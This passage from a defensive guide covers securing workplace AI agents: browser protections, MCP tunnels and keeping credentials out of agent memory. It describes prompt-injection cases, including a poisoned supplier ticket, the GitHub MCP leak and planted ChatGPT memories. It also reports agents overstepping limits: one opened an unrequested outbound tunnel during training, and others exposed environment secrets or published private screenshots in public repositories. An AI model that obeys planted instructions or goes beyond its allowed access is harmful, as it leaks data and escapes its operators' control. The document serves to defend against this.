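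INTACT suits tasks such as filling in a search form with words the user supplied. It doesn't yet suit the support worker's task, because the model can't see the ticket while it fills in the reply box. It also trusts whatever the website's own server sends, which would include a ticket a customer posted. If that ticket contained a link, the agent might open it without asking.

The researchers used different attacks, so the results below don't rank the systems.

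| Protection | Who writes the policy | Attacks that got through | Effect on ordinary tasks | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Origin Sets | Google | Not tested in these papers | Not tested in these papers | Hostile text on permitted sites |
| SOPGuard | Its developers | 53–73% | Within about 3 points of no protection | Leaks and harmful actions within one site |
| ceLLMate | Site developers or administrators | 0 of 12 | Not measured | Misuse of permitted actions |
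| SPIDES | Site operators, through labels, and the user | 0 of 56 | From 11 points lower to 9 points higher | Missing labels and the agent's own mistakes |
| INTACT | Its developers, following web standards | 12.8%, at most as consent requests | 3.7% of tasks lost, by an AI judge's estimate | Tasks that combine text from several elements |

ceLLMate, SPIDES and INTACT are research prototypes, so most employers will have to rely on simpler controls for now.

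### Allow only the sites the job needs

A site allowlist names the sites an agent may use and blocks the rest. It works best when it applies to every request the browser sends. Meng and colleagues blocked only the agent's command for opening an address and found that the agent could still reach the forbidden site by searching for it and clicking the result. An administrator can test for this by asking the agent to reach a blocked site through a search engine.

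Many pages also load images and scripts from other addresses, so a strict list may break them. Each address the administrator adds is another place where data could go. Meng and colleagues' example list for Amazon includes an advertising network. It is safer to start with only the main site and add an address when something the agent needs doesn't work.

Sites on an allowlist can still be unsafe. Iqbal cites a web survey in which 92% of pages included content from outside companies, and the median site among the top thousand used 66 such companies. The support portal also has to be on the list, even though strangers write its tickets. The allowlist can stop a misled agent from sending data to an unlisted site, but not from putting one customer's details in a reply to another customer.

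### Log out when the task allows it

A logged-out agent can't use the employee's account to place orders, change settings or read private pages. For public research, a temporary browser provides this protection with few drawbacks.

The employee may be logged in without realising it, through single sign-on or, as Zverev and colleagues note, through cookies that related sites share. Saved payment details are also a danger. In a test Iqbal describes, researchers asked Comet to buy a watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. A browser for logged-out work should therefore have no saved cards or addresses.

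Logging out doesn't remove information already in the agent's context. If the employee pastes a customer's record into the task, a hostile page could still get the agent to leak it.

### Save confirmations for steps that matter

A confirmation gives the employee a chance to stop a bad step, but people pay less attention when an agent asks too often. SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. At 20 tasks a day, that is about 37 requests, or roughly 8,000 in a working year of 220 days. Nearly all of them would be harmless, and the employee would probably learn to click "approve" without reading. The researchers assumed a user who could always tell safe requests from unsafe ones, so their zero attack rate doesn't account for this habit.

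INTACT would ask for approval less often, on 112 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks. But 58 of those involved cookie notices and similar dialogs, and 22 involved addresses belonging to the site itself. People get into the habit of approving when they see harmless requests like these, so it is worth removing them before adding new ones.

ceLLMate asks for approval at the start of a task, before the agent has read anything from an outsider, so an attacker can't shape the request. A request made mid-task can show exactly what the agent is about to do, but by then a misled agent may have told the employee that the step is necessary. The software should therefore show the recipient and the actual data instead of relying on the agent's description.

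For the support worker, that means confirming each reply before it goes out, with the customer's address and the full text on the screen. The agent can read tickets and write drafts without asking. It shouldn't be able to approve applications, create forwarding rules or export the customer list even with confirmation, because a tired employee might say yes.

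## Connect the agent to internal systems through a tunnel

The support worker's agent also requests invoices from the MCP server on the company's private network. These requests don't go through a web page, so a browser extension that checks web requests can't control them. A hosted agent runs on its provider's computers, outside the firewall, so the company has to open a path to the MCP server and decide what an agent using that path can do on the server.

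### Four ways to reach a private server

The quickest way to connect an agent to an internal system is to give the system's MCP server a public address. Anyone on the internet can then send it requests, and only the server's own login keeps strangers out. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the public internet, and 40.55% of them had no login. Most of the open servers sampled in the study were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's internal CRM server that lacked a login by mistake, and any visitor could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

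Other scans found many open servers. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 tested servers lacked OAuth. That figure includes servers that use a fixed key instead, and Zhou and colleagues' figure would be about 70% on the same measure. The cloud security company Wiz reports in *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* that about 42% of the exposed servers it studied returned real data to an anonymous caller, and about 10% exposed a sensitive system.

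Wiz partly blames old software, because nearly all of these servers still used the first version of MCP, which had no authentication. But Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports that 89.4% of the 12,520 services it found in April 2026 used the March 2025 version, which supports OAuth. The results may differ because the scanners requested different versions. Either way, upgrading doesn't add a login, because authentication is optional in MCP.

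A login can also be faulty. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. They had to leave out 316 servers with strict enterprise access controls, so the result probably overstates the problem at well-run companies. Still, a public server needs a correct login from its first day online.

A company can set its firewall to accept connections only from the AI provider's IP addresses. This blocks most outsiders, but the provider presumably uses the same addresses for its other customers, so the server still needs a login.

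A general-purpose tunnel service gives the MCP server a public address without opening the firewall, but the service may be able to read the traffic. The tunnel service ngrok, for example, decrypts HTTPS traffic in its cloud by default and encrypts it again before sending it on. Customers can set it up so that only their own machine decrypts the traffic.

A virtual private network (VPN) joins machines or whole networks over an encrypted connection. Kurylenko (2026), in *Making private MCP servers reachable without making them public*, argues that this gives far more access than connecting to one MCP server requires. Kurylenko writes for OpenAI, which offers an alternative. A company can limit a VPN's access with firewall rules, but the greater obstacle is that it can't normally install its VPN on the provider's computers. A VPN works better when the agent's tools run on machines the company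 controls. Anthropic introduced this option alongside its tunnels, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces MCP Tunnels for Private Agent Access to Internal Systems*.

Anthropic and OpenAI both released tunnels for MCP in May 2026. *Secure MCP Tunnel* (Vaughan, 2026) describes OpenAI's tunnel as a response to security policies that forbid opening the firewall to inbound connections.

| Path | Who can send requests to the server | Who can read the traffic, besides the company and the AI provider | Main drawback |
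|---|---|---|---|
| Public endpoint | Anyone, unless the firewall limits it | Nobody, with ordinary HTTPS | The server's login has to withstand the whole internet |
| General-purpose tunnel | Usually anyone who has the address | The tunnel service, unless the customer configures it otherwise | Another company to vet, and the server still needs a strong login |
| VPN | Machines on the joined networks | Nobody | Broad access by default, and rarely possible with a hosted agent |
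| MCP tunnel | The AI provider's products, for the organisations linked to the tunnel | Nobody | Dependence on the provider, and no control over what the agent requests |

The AI provider can read the results in every row, so a company that can't let the provider read its invoices shouldn't connect them by any of these paths.

### One request through Anthropic's tunnel

Suppose the company's engineers have set up Anthropic's tunnel and named the route to the invoice server "invoices". A request then travels as follows.

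1. A program called cloudflared, inside the company's network, opens a connection out to Cloudflare, the network company that carries the traffic. It keeps this connection open.
2. The support worker asks for an invoice. Claude sends the request to a hostname made up of "invoices" and the domain that Anthropic assigned to the company's tunnel.
3. Anthropic encrypts the request for the company's proxy and sends it through Cloudflare and cloudflared, which can't decrypt it.
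4. The proxy, an Anthropic program that the company runs, decrypts the request and uses the hostname to find the invoice server. It checks that the server's address is in an allowed private range, then forwards the request.
5. The invoice travels back along the same path.

The firewall registers only an outgoing connection on port 7844. Vendors call this "outbound-only", but Anthropic's *Architecture and components* points out that the phrase describes only the connection, while requests travel inward. Administrators should therefore treat the tunnel as an entrance to the network, even though the firewall has no inbound rule for it.

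Two layers of encryption protect the traffic. The outer layer runs between Anthropic and Cloudflare, and each side proves its identity with a certificate. The inner layer runs from Anthropic to the proxy, and only the company holds the proxy's private key. According to Anthropic's *MCP tunnels*, Cloudflare can still observe the address of the company's tunnel machine, the timing and volume of traffic, and the tunnel's assigned subdomain. These details might reveal when employees use the agent, but not which customers they ask about.

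By default, the proxy's address check allows all three standard ranges of private addresses. These contain about 17.9 million addresses and cover nearly every machine on a typical company network. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels security* recommends allowing only the smallest ranges that include the company's MCP servers. If an invoice server is the company's only MCP server, the range can be a single address.

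The check is meant to prevent server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to an address the attacker can't reach directly. A common target is the internal address that cloud services use to issue temporary credentials. The default ranges exclude that address, but the check covers only the proxy's own requests. If the MCP server offers a tool that fetches any web address, the server makes the request itself and the proxy can't stop it. Wiz used this kind of attack to obtain temporary cloud credentials from a small number of exposed servers. The invoice server doesn't need a tool that fetches any web address.

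Anthropic's tunnels are still a research preview with no uptime commitment, and Enterprise customers have to request access. A support team that looks up invoices through a tunnel should therefore have another way to do it.

### One request through OpenAI's tunnel

OpenAI's design has no connection that waits for incoming requests. A program inside the network asks for them instead.

1. The company runs OpenAI's tunnel client near the invoice server. Its engineers give the client the tunnel's ID, a key and the server's private address.
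2. The client asks OpenAI over ordinary HTTPS whether any requests are waiting. OpenAI can hold this question open for a while before it answers.
3. The support worker asks ChatGPT for an invoice. ChatGPT sends the request to an address at OpenAI, where it joins a queue.
4. The client collects the request and passes it to the invoice server.
5. The client sends the invoice to OpenAI in another outgoing message, and OpenAI passes it to ChatGPT.

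OpenAI relays the requests and responses, including any login token that ChatGPT sends for the MCP server, according to OpenAI's *Architecture*. No separate tunnel company carries the traffic, which Kurylenko presents as an advantage for security reviews. The tunnel client's code is open source, so a company can inspect what runs inside its network.

The client can also use a component called Harpoon to reach web APIs that have no MCP server. The company registers each API under a label, such as "shipping-status", with a fixed address and a list of permitted methods. The agent can use the label but can't choose another address, according to OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel*. Harpoon also limits how much data a response may contain. A label restricts the agent to one API, but if that API accepts any customer's number, the agent can still look up any customer.

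OpenAI's tunnel is harder to detect with a firewall than Anthropic's. Anthropic's uses an unusual port, which a firewall can block for every machine except the approved tunnel machine. OpenAI's client uses the standard HTTPS port and, by default, the same address as OpenAI's other APIs. Kurylenko wants developers to be able to connect a server on their laptop without waiting for a firewall change, but the firewall team may then never review the connection.

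The company controls the tunnel through permissions in its OpenAI organisation. An employee needs one permission to create or edit a tunnel and another to run or use it. But OpenAI also supports tunnels in personal accounts, where the employer's permissions presumably don't apply, so an employee could connect an internal server to a private ChatGPT account. To prevent this, the administrator can block connections to OpenAI from every machine that can reach sensitive servers, except the approved tunnel machine.

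### What a thief could do with the keys

In Anthropic's design, the company holds the tunnel token, which lets cloudflared connect to the tunnel, and the private key, which lets the proxy prove its identity and decrypt requests. Anthropic says a thief with both could impersonate the proxy and read requests, including OAuth tokens.

The thief could presumably also send back false answers. If Claude asked for a supplier's bank details, the thief could send a different account number or add instructions for the agent. But the thief couldn't use the two secrets to send requests into the company's network, because the tunnel's hostnames accept connections only from Claude. A stolen OAuth token would be more useful if the thief could reach the invoice server some other way, or if the token worked for another service.

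The two secrets are often stored together, which weakens the protection of requiring both. Anthropic's automated set-up with Docker Compose, a tool for running programs in containers, leaves the token and private keys in the same folder, so anyone who copies the folder gets both. The administrator should restrict who can read the folder and keep it out of backups that many people can open. If someone may have stolen the secrets, Anthropic advises stopping the tunnel, cancelling its token and replacing the OAuth tokens issued by the affected MCP servers.

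OpenAI's client logs in with a runtime key. Someone with that key and the tunnel's ID could probably run another client and collect requests meant for the real one. The connection can also use a client certificate, which has its own private key. OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel client* (2026) describes a separate admin key for creating, changing and deleting tunnels and warns against using it for the everyday client. If the admin key isn't on the tunnel machine, an intruder there can't use it to create more tunnels.

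### A tunnel doesn't decide what the agent may request

A tunnel controls which AI provider and organisation can connect, but not which invoices an employee or agent may read. Anthropic states that its tunnel carries traffic to the MCP server but "does not authenticate to it". If the invoice server has no login of its own, it can't distinguish a support worker from the finance director, so anyone in the company who can use the connector gets the same data.

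Anthropic lists OAuth on each MCP server as one of three layers that protect every request. But the customer has to configure it, so a new tunnel may have only the other two. OpenAI also says a server behind its tunnel may need an OAuth token.

If the company's login server is also private, login may fail even though the MCP server works, because OpenAI's tunnel doesn't automatically carry traffic to the login server. An engineer in a hurry might then remove the login because the connection is already encrypted. Delaying the project until the login works would be much safer.

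### A poisoned ticket on an encrypted path

Suppose a supplier emails the company's accounts department. The mail system turns the email into a ticket in an internal tracker that only employees can open. The tracker and the invoice database each have an MCP server behind the tunnel.

The sender of the email asks about a late payment. The sender also tells whoever handles the email that the reply must settle a pricing dispute by listing what the company pays two named competitors. An accounts employee asks the agent to answer the day's tickets.

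The agent requests the ticket through the tunnel, reads the supplier's text and treats it as part of the job. It then requests the competitors' invoices. This request passes every check in the tunnel because it comes from Claude, belongs to the right organisation and goes to an approved server. The agent puts the prices in its reply, and the tracker emails them to the supplier.

The encryption worked throughout, protecting first the supplier's text and then the competitors' invoices on their way to an agent that was about to reveal the invoices. The tracker therefore belongs in the reach table among the sources that outsiders can write to, even though they can't log in to it. The same applies to other internal systems that store outsiders' text, such as a folder of job applications.

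What the supplier can obtain depends on the invoice server:

- A narrow server returns only the invoices of the supplier who sent the ticket. The competitors' prices stay private, provided that the employee's software, and not the agent, tells the server which ticket is open.
- A broader server returns invoices for any supplier the agent names, so the attack works.
- A server that runs any database command from an administrator's account could also expose salaries or delete the invoices.

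Engineers may build one general tool because it is quicker than building ten specific ones. Wiz found a business reporting system on the internet whose MCP server let anonymous callers list all connected databases and run any query on them. A tunnel would have kept those callers out, but a misled agent inside the company would have had the same access.

Wiz also says such misuse is hard to notice because the MCP server often stores one database credential and uses it for every request. The database receives a valid query from its usual client, with no failed login to raise an alarm.

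### The GitHub leak

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 26, 2025) demonstrates this kind of leak with GitHub's MCP server, which Willison used as an example of one tool that supplies all three parts of the trifecta. The attack targeted a test account with one public code repository and several private ones.

Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers posted one containing instructions for an agent. The account's user then asked Claude 4 Opus, in the Claude desktop app, to look at the repository's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone could read. The pull request included the user's salary, a plan to move to South America and the names of private projects.

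The data was made up for the test, but the case shows that an agent can leak data even when every tool works as designed. Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and concluded that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by changing the server alone. By default, the desktop app asked users to approve each tool call, but the researchers note that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

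Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session. This rule would have stopped the leak, because the agent read from private repositories and wrote to a public one. It would also block legitimate tasks that need two repositories. Invariant sells software that enforces such rules, but a user can get much of the benefit by giving the agent a GitHub token that covers only the public repository. A similar rule for the accounts department would limit each session to one supplier.

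In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for passwords and keys. This addresses a common kind of theft, but the scan wouldn't flag a salary or a travel plan. It would also miss a company's confidential prices, because they look like any other numbers.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) cites the GitHub case in its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. The NSA attributes the attack to permissions that covered all of a user's repositories, which matches the demonstration. It also refers to "malicious or compromised tools", but the tools in Invariant's demonstration were neither, so an administrator who checks tools only for malicious code would miss this attack.

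### Protections behind the tunnel

#### Check which employee is asking

The NSA criticises MCP for letting developers decide whether to link a session to a person's identity. OAuth on the MCP server provides that link, but the server also has to apply the employee's own permissions to each query. If it queries the database with one powerful account instead, anyone who can log in can reach all the data that account can.

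Per-user permissions would keep salaries out of the reply to the supplier if the accounts employee can't see salaries. They wouldn't protect the competitors' prices, because that employee's job includes reading every supplier's invoices. The session still needs a limit, such as one supplier at a time.

#### Separate reading from writing

The NSA notes that many MCP servers don't distinguish permission to read from permission to create, change or delete. Separate servers are a simple way to make that distinction, though the NSA doesn't prescribe them. The invoice server can use a read-only database account, so even a faulty tool can't delete records. A second server can offer the few changes the job requires, such as marking a ticket as answered.

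Both vendors' tunnels can carry requests to several servers, so the split doesn't need a second tunnel. But the split does little to prevent leaks if every session uses both servers. In the example, the agent needs only reading tools to draft the reply, which an employee can then confirm and send.

#### Keep tools for sensitive data apart

The NSA recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, so that a weather service, for example, isn't in the same group as health records. One reason is that an agent can pass information between servers that have no direct connection. The guidance describes a demonstration in which a malicious MCP server used its tool descriptions to get an agent to expose a user's WhatsApp messages, which the agent could read through a separate, trusted server. The malicious server looked harmless at installation and changed its instructions after its second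 use.

An administrator who reviews a server only once could miss such a change. It is safer not to use outside servers in any session that can read invoices. If an outside server is necessary, the company can run its own copy of a version it has checked.

#### Limit routes and outgoing connections

Each server behind the tunnel should have its own route, and engineers should delete unused routes. The tunnel machine needs access only to those servers and the vendor's tunnel addresses, so a firewall can block its other connections. If an intruder takes over the machine, the firewall can then keep them out of other systems, such as payroll.

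The NSA also recommends a filtering proxy that allows outgoing connections only to specific addresses and by specific methods. The invoice server needs to reach its database and probably nothing on the internet, so the proxy can block all other outgoing connections. This filter is useful even without an attacker. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that, during the training of the ROME model, an agent opened an outbound tunnel that nobody had requested, and that the researchers discovered its behaviour through firewall alerts.

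Outgoing filters wouldn't have stopped the supplier's attack, because the invoices left through the approved tunnel and the prices left through the tracker's normal email. Filters block unapproved channels, so the company still has to control what the agent puts into approved ones.

#### Log requests at the MCP server

The NSA advises recording every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved. In the earlier example, the log would show that an employee's session opened the supplier's ticket and then requested two competitors' invoices. Someone could set an alert for that pattern, but it would also go off when an employee had a good reason to compare prices.

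The company needs to keep this log on its own server because neither vendor's tunnel can record which database rows the invoice server read. Cloudflare can record only when data moved and how much. ChatGPT's compliance logs record when ChatGPT uses the connected application, but OpenAI doesn't include individual tunnel requests in them.

#### Look for servers nobody approved

The NSA recommends regularly scanning the company's network for MCP servers that lack a login or that someone installed without approval. An outside scan like Censys' can't find a server that is reachable only through a tunnel, so the company has to scan from inside. Even an inside scan may miss a server that accepts connections only from a developer's laptop, so the administrator should also look for a tunnel client when listing the laptop's local programs for the reach table, and ask the developer which account it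 connects to.

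## Keep passwords and keys out of memory files, logs and settings

The invoice server behind the tunnel logs in to its database with a password. Suppose a query fails, and an engineer asks a coding agent to find out why. The agent finds the password in the server's settings file and proposes a command that uses it to connect to the database, with the password in the command's text. The engineer approves the command and tells the agent not to ask again. Once the query works, the agent writes the connection instructions, including the password, in its memory file. The engineer saves the project to the company's code repository, and a backup runs overnight.

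Nobody has attacked the company, but there are now seven new copies of the password.

| Place | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's context | The agent, and so anyone whose text misleads it | Until the conversation ends, and again if someone resumes it |
| The provider's servers | The provider, any reseller in between and anyone who breaks in | As long as the contract and settings allow, if the provider follows them |
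| The local transcript | Programs running under the engineer's account, and sometimes other accounts | Until the engineer or the agent's software deletes it |
| The memory file | The same programs, and every later session that loads the file | Until someone removes the line |
| The saved command approval | The same programs, and everyone who gets a copy of the file | Until someone edits the file |
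| The repository | Everyone with access, or anyone at all if it is public | Indefinitely, in old versions and other people's copies |
| The backup | Whoever can restore it | Until the backup expires |

### The model's context and the provider's servers

A language model keeps no record between steps, so the agent's software sends it the conversation so far at each step. Once the password is in the conversation, the software usually sends it to the provider again every time. Malicious instructions in a ticket that the agent reads later in the same conversation might also get the agent to reveal the password.

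An agent can pick up a secret without opening a settings file. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. They searched a random tenth of the 170,226 skills on a public marketplace, or 17,022 skills, for risky handling of credentials. They then ran the 3,156 suspicious ones in Claude Code with fake credentials. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with a hostile instruction in the material it processed. After a manual review, they confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, and judged 83 of these malicious and the other 437 careless.

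Leftover debugging code accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 faults in the careless skills. Developers often make a program print a token to check that a login works. When an agent runs the program, the agent's software passes the output to the model, so the token ends up in the model's context. One skill for Google Workspace printed both an access token and the refresh token that renews it.

The study defines a leak broadly, counting credentials that reached the model's context even if no outsider read them. Its claim that 466 of the skills leak during normal execution also looks too strong. By its own classification, 237 of the 520 leaked at most once in three ordinary runs and counted as vulnerable because of the hostile runs. The finding about printed output is better supported, and a company can act on it by removing any lines in its own skills that print credentials.

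Customers can't inspect what happens on a provider's servers. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the security vendor Dragos tested AI services by sending them two million prompts containing decoy secrets. According to KIberblick's *Dragos* (2026), each decoy existed nowhere else, so any attempt to use one showed that somebody had read the prompt. Intruders had broken into at least three companies that run models for customers, and none knew until Dragos contacted them. Intermediaries also read prompts and passed them on, even when the request was marked for zero data retention, under which a provider should store nothing. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, then removed three providers and stopped treating 125 endpoints as eligible for zero retention.

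The test doesn't show how often this happens at the large model makers. But a retention setting is a promise by the provider, so the engineer shouldn't rely on it to protect a live password.

### Transcripts and settings on the engineer's machine

Many agents save a transcript of each conversation on the user's disk so the user can resume it later. They also keep their own logins there, along with the keys for any MCP servers they connect to. In 2025, Trail of Bits warned that some agents' settings files were world-readable, meaning every account on the machine could open them.

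This has since improved, but only for some tools. Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (May 2026) examined where 14 AI tools store credentials on Windows, macOS and Linux. Claude Code kept its login in a file that only its owner could read on Linux, and in the system's encrypted keychain on macOS. GitHub Copilot also used the operating system's credential store, but fell back to plain text on Linux machines that lacked one. Claude's desktop app still kept its MCP settings in plain text, and on Macs the file was often world-readable. Cursor's conversation logs were world-readable too. Permissions on the folders above a world-readable file can still keep other accounts out, so an administrator should check both file and folder permissions.

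The review by Netwrix, which sells security software, lists storage locations but doesn't measure how many users have exposed keys. The MCP settings file deserves attention first, because one file may hold the keys to a code repository, the company chat and a database. Netwrix cites a count by Trend Micro, another vendor, in which 48% of 19,402 MCP servers came with a recommendation to store credentials in plain text. It also warns that VS Code uploads the settings file of Cline, a coding agent for that editor, to GitHub's cloud if the user has turned on settings sync.

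Stricter file permissions protect against other accounts, but not against malware running under the engineer's own account. Mini Shai-Hulud, an attack through software packages, searches for more than 80 environment variables and more than 130 file paths, according to *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. Environment variables are named values that the operating system gives to a program when it starts, and developers often put passwords in them. Such malware can also read a plain-text transcript, so the password should not be in the transcript at all.

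### Memory and instruction files

Most coding agents load an instruction file, a kind of memory file, from the project folder at the start of every session. It is meant for conventions such as how to run the tests, but people also paste keys into it. Radware's *The New .env* measured how often this happens in public GitHub repositories.

Radware's researchers collected about 100,000 instruction files of nine types from about 45,000 repositories. They searched the files with broad patterns, had Claude Haiku sort the matches, and then checked by hand every match it labelled a real secret. They found about 100 valuable credentials, such as keys to paid AI services and passwords to live databases, and about 300 weaker ones, such as those for test systems. Of the keys they could safely check with the issuing service, 60% still worked.

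The published counts imply that about 0.12% of files in the six worst-affected types held a valuable credential and 0.44% held a credential of either kind. These rates are low, and Radware has a reason to make them sound alarming because it sells protection for AI agents. But the sample contains only files that people chose to publish, and engineers may well be less careful with private ones. The nine types also leave out CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads, and AGENTS.md, which Codex and other agents use.

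In two-thirds of the affected repositories, the key didn't appear in the project's other documentation. A company that checks only its README files and set-up guides would miss most of these leaks. The researchers didn't compare the instruction files with the source code, so some of the keys may have been there too.

Radware concludes that people typed most of the keys, because only 10% to 16% of the commits (saved versions of a project) that added them showed signs of AI authorship. This is weak evidence, since a person can commit a line written by an agent without labeling it. Radware also found agents that had saved keys on their own, under a heading for added memories. In Chen and colleagues' study, 72% of the skills with keys written into them showed signs of AI-assisted development, though published skills are a different population. Who added a key makes little difference to the engineer,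 because a key in the instruction file goes back into the model's context at the start of every session.

### Saved command approvals

Claude Code can save an approved command word for word in a settings file inside the project, so that the same command runs without a prompt next time. Any password in the command is saved with it. The engineer may have unintentionally created a copy of the password this way by choosing not to be asked again.

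Apiiro, which sells software security tools, searched public GitHub for this file in November 2026. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that 1,122 of the 104,185 copies found (about 1.1%) held at least one secret. Those 1,122 copies held 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords. Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets worked, but one company it notified confirmed that its key had been live.

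The risk grows as approvals accumulate. According to KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026), one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files smaller than 500 bytes. An administrator with limited time can start with the largest files. Of 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, only Claude Code saved complete commands this way by default.

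To keep the file out of repositories, Claude Code adds it to a list of files that git, the usual version-control program, ignores on that computer. It does this when it first writes the file. But the list isn't shared with the project, so a colleague's computer may not ignore the file. The list also has no effect on a file that someone has already committed. In 539 of 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit naming Claude as co-author had changed the file, which suggests that the agent often commits the file itself. In a first-hand account on ironPeak, a security professional describes finding database passwords and API keys in an approvals file only after committing it.

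The file can also end up in published software. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes a scan by Lakera, an AI security vendor, of about 46,500 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Lakera found the approvals file in 428 packages, and 33 of those files, or one in 13, held live credentials. That is a much higher rate than Apiiro's one in 93. The two companies may have counted secrets differently, and 33 files is a small number, so neither rate is a good forecast for a particular company.

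Anthropic's head of Claude Code said in November that the team was considering removing secrets from saved approvals, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). For now, an engineer who has to approve a command containing a password should approve it for one use only.

### Repositories keep what people delete

If the engineer notices the password in the repository and deletes the file, the old version stays in the project's history, where anyone with access can open it. Apiiro found 734 further secrets that appeared only in older versions of approval files. Other people's copies of a repository, called forks, don't pick up the deletion either. After developers removed credentials from 107 repositories in Chen and colleagues' study, the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks.

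People are also slow to notice exposed secrets. In half of the repositories with a secret in the current approvals file, the file had been public for at least 217 days.

Attackers can try stolen keys very quickly. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy computers that offered fake Amazon cloud keys to anyone who requested the right file. Over six days, an operator with a list of likely file names stole 53 keys and tried to use each one within ten seconds. The list included settings files for Claude and Cursor. The decoys served their files openly over the web, so the test doesn't measure the danger to a private repository. But a company that copies a whole project folder, including agent settings, to its public web server may have no time to react.

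### Agents that work around an obstacle

In two cases from autumn 2026, an agent exposed company data while doing an ordinary task. One is the November leak mentioned earlier, in which a coding assistant without its settings file read all the computer's environment variables. Udinmwen reports that the assistant was doing a routine code review and exposed tokens for an HR system and passwords for live systems. It had repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions, and it later acknowledged the leak.

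The article carries a tag for a product of NordLayer, a security vendor, so the account may come from a company with something to sell. The account is still plausible. An agent can quickly find one missing value by reading everything, and a warning given in one conversation doesn't affect the next unless someone saves it. The company in the account needed a control outside the conversation, such as an environment with no production passwords in it.

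In the other case, PixelLeak, developers had asked coding agents to change the look of a program and attach before-and-after screenshots for colleagues to review. GitHub's tool for attaching images works in a web browser, but the agents were using a command line, so many of them created a public repository and put the screenshots there.

Glow's *PixelLeak*, published on September 29, counts more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. Glow sells software for managing AI on company computers. One agent working for a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees published a utility company's billing records. In 93% of cases the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, so a security team that checked only the company's GitHub account would have missed them. About a third of the affected organisations had developers using gitshot, a small tool that publishes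 screenshots in the same way.

Glow reproduced the workaround with Claude Opus 5. In its recorded reasoning, the agent noted that the project was private and that reviewers couldn't see images stored there. It created a public repository anyway, evidently giving priority to the reviewers. An employer could prevent this by blocking the agent from creating public repositories and giving it a private place to store images where reviewers can see them.

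### An instruction saved once can return for months

Within a week, more than a dozen agents at one software company in the PixelLeak study had saved the workaround as a skill to use on every development ticket, and they published more than a thousand screenshots and recordings. No attacker was involved, but an attacker can use memory in the same way.

A customer's ticket could get the support agent to save a note to send copies of all invoices to a certain address. When the agent loads the note a month later, the ticket is closed, so a filter that checks incoming tickets won't catch it. The agent sees only its own note, with no sign that the instruction came from a customer.

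Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this kind of attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in 2024. A web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to send the user's messages and ChatGPT's answers to Rehberger's server by including them in the address of an image. The instruction still worked in new conversations. OpenAI fixed the leak that September by stopping the app from loading such addresses. Web pages could still plant memories, so users still had to review their saved memories and delete any they didn't recognise.

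Sonar describes Mini Shai-Hulud as the first real-world supply-chain attack designed to persist through coding agents' sessions.

The lesson of ChatGPT's fix is to control what gets into memory as well as where data can go. The safest option is to let the support agent read its memory file but not change it. If the agent needs to save notes, software outside the model should record which ticket each note came from, and an employee should approve any note that contains an instruction. Facts such as "this customer pays in euros" are less dangerous, but an attacker could still plant a false one, such as a wrong bank account number. Each customer should have a separate memory, so that a planted note can't affect work for the others. After a suspected attack, the administrator should restore a copy of the memory file saved before the agent read the hostile text. Starting a new conversation isn't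 enough, because the agent would load the planted note again.

### Protections, in the order to apply them

#### Supply secrets at run time

The password should go straight to the program that needs it when that program starts. In the example, the invoice server can get the password from a secret manager, a service that stores credentials and releases them to approved programs. The agent then asks the server for an invoice and never handles the password. Instruction files and MCP settings should refer to the secret only by name, such as the name of an environment variable.

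Storing a secret in an environment variable keeps it out of the project's files, but the agent may still be able to read it. If the agent runs commands in an environment that contains the password, it can print the password, as the November leak shows. The invoice server should therefore run under its own account, and the agent should start without the server's secrets in its environment. If the agent has to log in somewhere, a credential broker can log in for it without revealing the secret.

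#### Deny the agent access to secret files

Some agents let users set rules listing files the agent may not read. Knostic, which sells protection for coding agents, recommends such rules for Claude Code but says they aren't guaranteed to work. A rule may block the agent's own file-reading tool but not a command or script that opens the same file.

Keeping secret files out of the agent's reach is more reliable. Knostic suggests moving them out of the project folder and running the agent in a container, a closed-off environment with access only to the folders its owner chooses. The container shouldn't include the engineer's home folder, because many of the credential files Netwrix catalogued are there. Some work will then take longer. An agent without the database password can't diagnose a failed login, so the engineer may have to test the login personally or give the agent a test database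 with invented invoices.

#### Scan before each memory write

Software can check a note for secrets before the agent saves it. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which adds security controls to OpenClaw agents, compares the text with 14 patterns before each memory write, so a blocked note never gets into later sessions or backups.

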